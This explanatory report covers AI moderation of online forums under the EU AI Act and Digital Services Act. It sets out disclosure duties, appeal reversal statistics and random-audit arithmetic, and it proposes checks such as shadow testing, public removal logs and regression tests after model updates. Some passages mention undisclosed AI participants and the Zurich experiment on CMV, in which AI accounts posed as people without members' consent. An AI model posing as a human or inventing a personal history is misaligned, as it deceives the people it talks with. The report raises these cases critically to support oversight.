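| AI system | Does Article 50 require disclosure to members? |
|---|---|
| AI participant that replies to members | Yes, and an AI agent must also disclose whom it acts for |
| AI facilitator that converses with members | Yes |
| AI moderator that filters comments silently | Probably not, since spam filters are outside the rule |
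| System that ranks comments | No |
| Wording help for a member who posts the text herself | Generally not |
| AI summary published to inform people about a public issue | Yes, unless a person checks its substance and someone takes editorial responsibility |

Members need to learn which replies come from an AI system by the time they first interact with it. A general notice that the website uses AI is not enough. The European Commission also expects such a system to disclose that it is AI when someone asks.

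People who use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes have no duties as deployers under the Act. An unpaid moderator who posts AI summaries may fall under this exemption. The provider of a chatbot must still design it to disclose that it is an AI, even if a volunteer runs it. So the law covers an undisclosed AI participant more clearly than a silent AI moderator. For the silent moderator, Joel has to rely on the DSA.

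### How often appeals succeed

Appeals in the EU often succeed. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that users challenged 165 million decisions through platforms' own complaint systems and that platforms reversed 30% of them. In the first half of 2025, settlement bodies overturned 52% of the cases they closed about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok.

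Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) gives more detail about one settlement body, which covers six social media platforms but not Reddit. It made about 10,300 decisions between April 2025 and March 2026. In 72% of them, the platform had not supplied the content, so the centre ruled for the user by default. These default rulings reflect the platforms' poor cooperation and don't measure how well they moderated.

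The centre could review the content in 2,907 cases and disagreed with the platform in 59% of them. It overturned 52% of decisions to remove content and 63% of decisions to leave up reported content. For hate speech, it overturned 45% of removals and 70% of decisions to leave a post up. Platforms therefore wrongly remove some content and wrongly leave some up, so an AI moderator that removed less would not correct all of these mistakes.

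Winning such a case may not help much. The centre took 65 days on average, and most arguments are over by then. Its decisions are not binding, and platforms do not consistently report whether they followed them.

The largest platforms must commission independent audits of their compliance with the DSA, but a platform can have a compliant complaints system and still remove many acceptable comments. KPMG's *2024/2025 Digital Services Act Audit Report Analysis* (2026) found that 79% of the auditors' opinions were positive, up from 72% a year earlier, and 6% were negative, down from 11%.

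Platforms also submit their statements of reasons to a public database. *Trading nuance for scale?* (Papaevangelou and Votta, 2025) analysed 439 million of them to study automation and where in Europe platforms apply restrictions. The database contains the platforms' reasons but not the posts, so outsiders cannot judge whether the reasons were right.

### What a random audit adds

Reversal figures do not measure how often moderation goes wrong overall, because people choose which decisions to challenge. Suppose an AI moderator removes 1,000 comments in a month. Authors appeal 50 of the removals, and the moderators reverse 20. A forum that counted only reversals would report an error rate of 2%.

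The moderators then draw 200 of the 1,000 removals at random, including any that authors appealed, and find that 30 were mistakes. That is 15%, which implies about 150 mistakes in the whole month. The usual margin of error for a sample is:

0.15 ± 1.96 × √(0.15 × 0.85 ÷ 200) = 0.15 ± 0.05

The true number is therefore probably between 100 and 200. Appeals corrected 20 mistakes and left about 130 in place:

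| | Removals | Mistakes | Share mistaken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appealed | 50 | 20 | 40% |
| Not appealed | 950 | about 130 | about 14% |
| All | 1,000 | about 150 | about 15% |

People whose comments were wrongly removed were more likely to appeal, but most still didn't. Some may not have noticed the removal, and others may have left the forum or thought an appeal was pointless. A low number of appeals is therefore poor evidence that an AI moderator works well.

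Auditors may defer to the model if they know that it removed every comment in the sample. Moderators can avoid this by mixing in comments that stayed up and hiding the model's decisions. Two people should judge each comment separately, and the forum should report how often they disagreed.

A sample of 200 is also too small to compare groups of members. If only 20 of the comments came from speakers of one dialect, the margin of error for that group would be about 16 percentage points, so the auditors would need to sample more of that group's comments.

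An audit of removals also misses violations that the model left up. These are harder to find because they are rare. In the earlier example of a forum with 10,000 comments, the model left up 9,245, of which 30 broke a rule. A random sample of 200 of the comments left up would contain fewer than one violation on average. Auditors would find more by sampling comments that members had reported, although this would miss violations that nobody reported.

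### Checks a forum can run

Before the system has any effect, the model can record its verdicts on new comments for a few weeks while people moderate as usual without seeing those verdicts. The moderators can then review the cases where they and the model disagreed and decide which rules it can handle. New comments are a better test than old ones because they include the topics and slang the model will face.

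Once the system is running, the forum could randomly select one in ten of the comments the model would remove for minor offences, send them to a human moderator, and leave them visible in the meantime. If the model flagged 755 comments, as in the earlier example, about 75 would go to the moderator, and about 48 of those would break no rule. The same test could help show whether instant removal improves the discussion. It should never include threats or private information.

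A public log of removals lets members check the system themselves. Each entry could give the rule applied, the model's version, whether a person confirmed the removal, and the result of any appeal. Republishing every removed comment would spread abuse and private details, so the full text could go only to auditors who agree to keep it confidential. In a divided community, each side could nominate an auditor.

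The log should record the model's version because an update can change decisions even when the rule stays the same. Moderators could keep a fixed set of 300 past cases, including difficult ones, and rerun them after each update. They should first run the old version on the set twice, since some verdicts may change by chance. If the update changes 12 verdicts, they can read those cases before the new version removes anything. This check works only if the platform announces updates in advance and lets communities delay them.

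Holding back removals is an experiment on members, so it needs their consent. The Zurich experiment on CMV showed how much damage researchers can do without consent. The AI Act would not necessarily prevent a similar experiment, because its disclosure duties do not cover systems developed and used solely for scientific research. The European Commission's example is researchers testing whether people can tell an AI system from a human in conversation. Research ethics and data protection rules still apply.

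A forum can set its own, stricter standard. Moderators could describe the kinds of experiment they want to run, ask members to approve them, and let individuals opt out. They would not have to reveal who is in which group until the experiment ends. Members could also set limits in advance, for example by allowing tests of different removal messages but forbidding AI accounts with invented personal histories.
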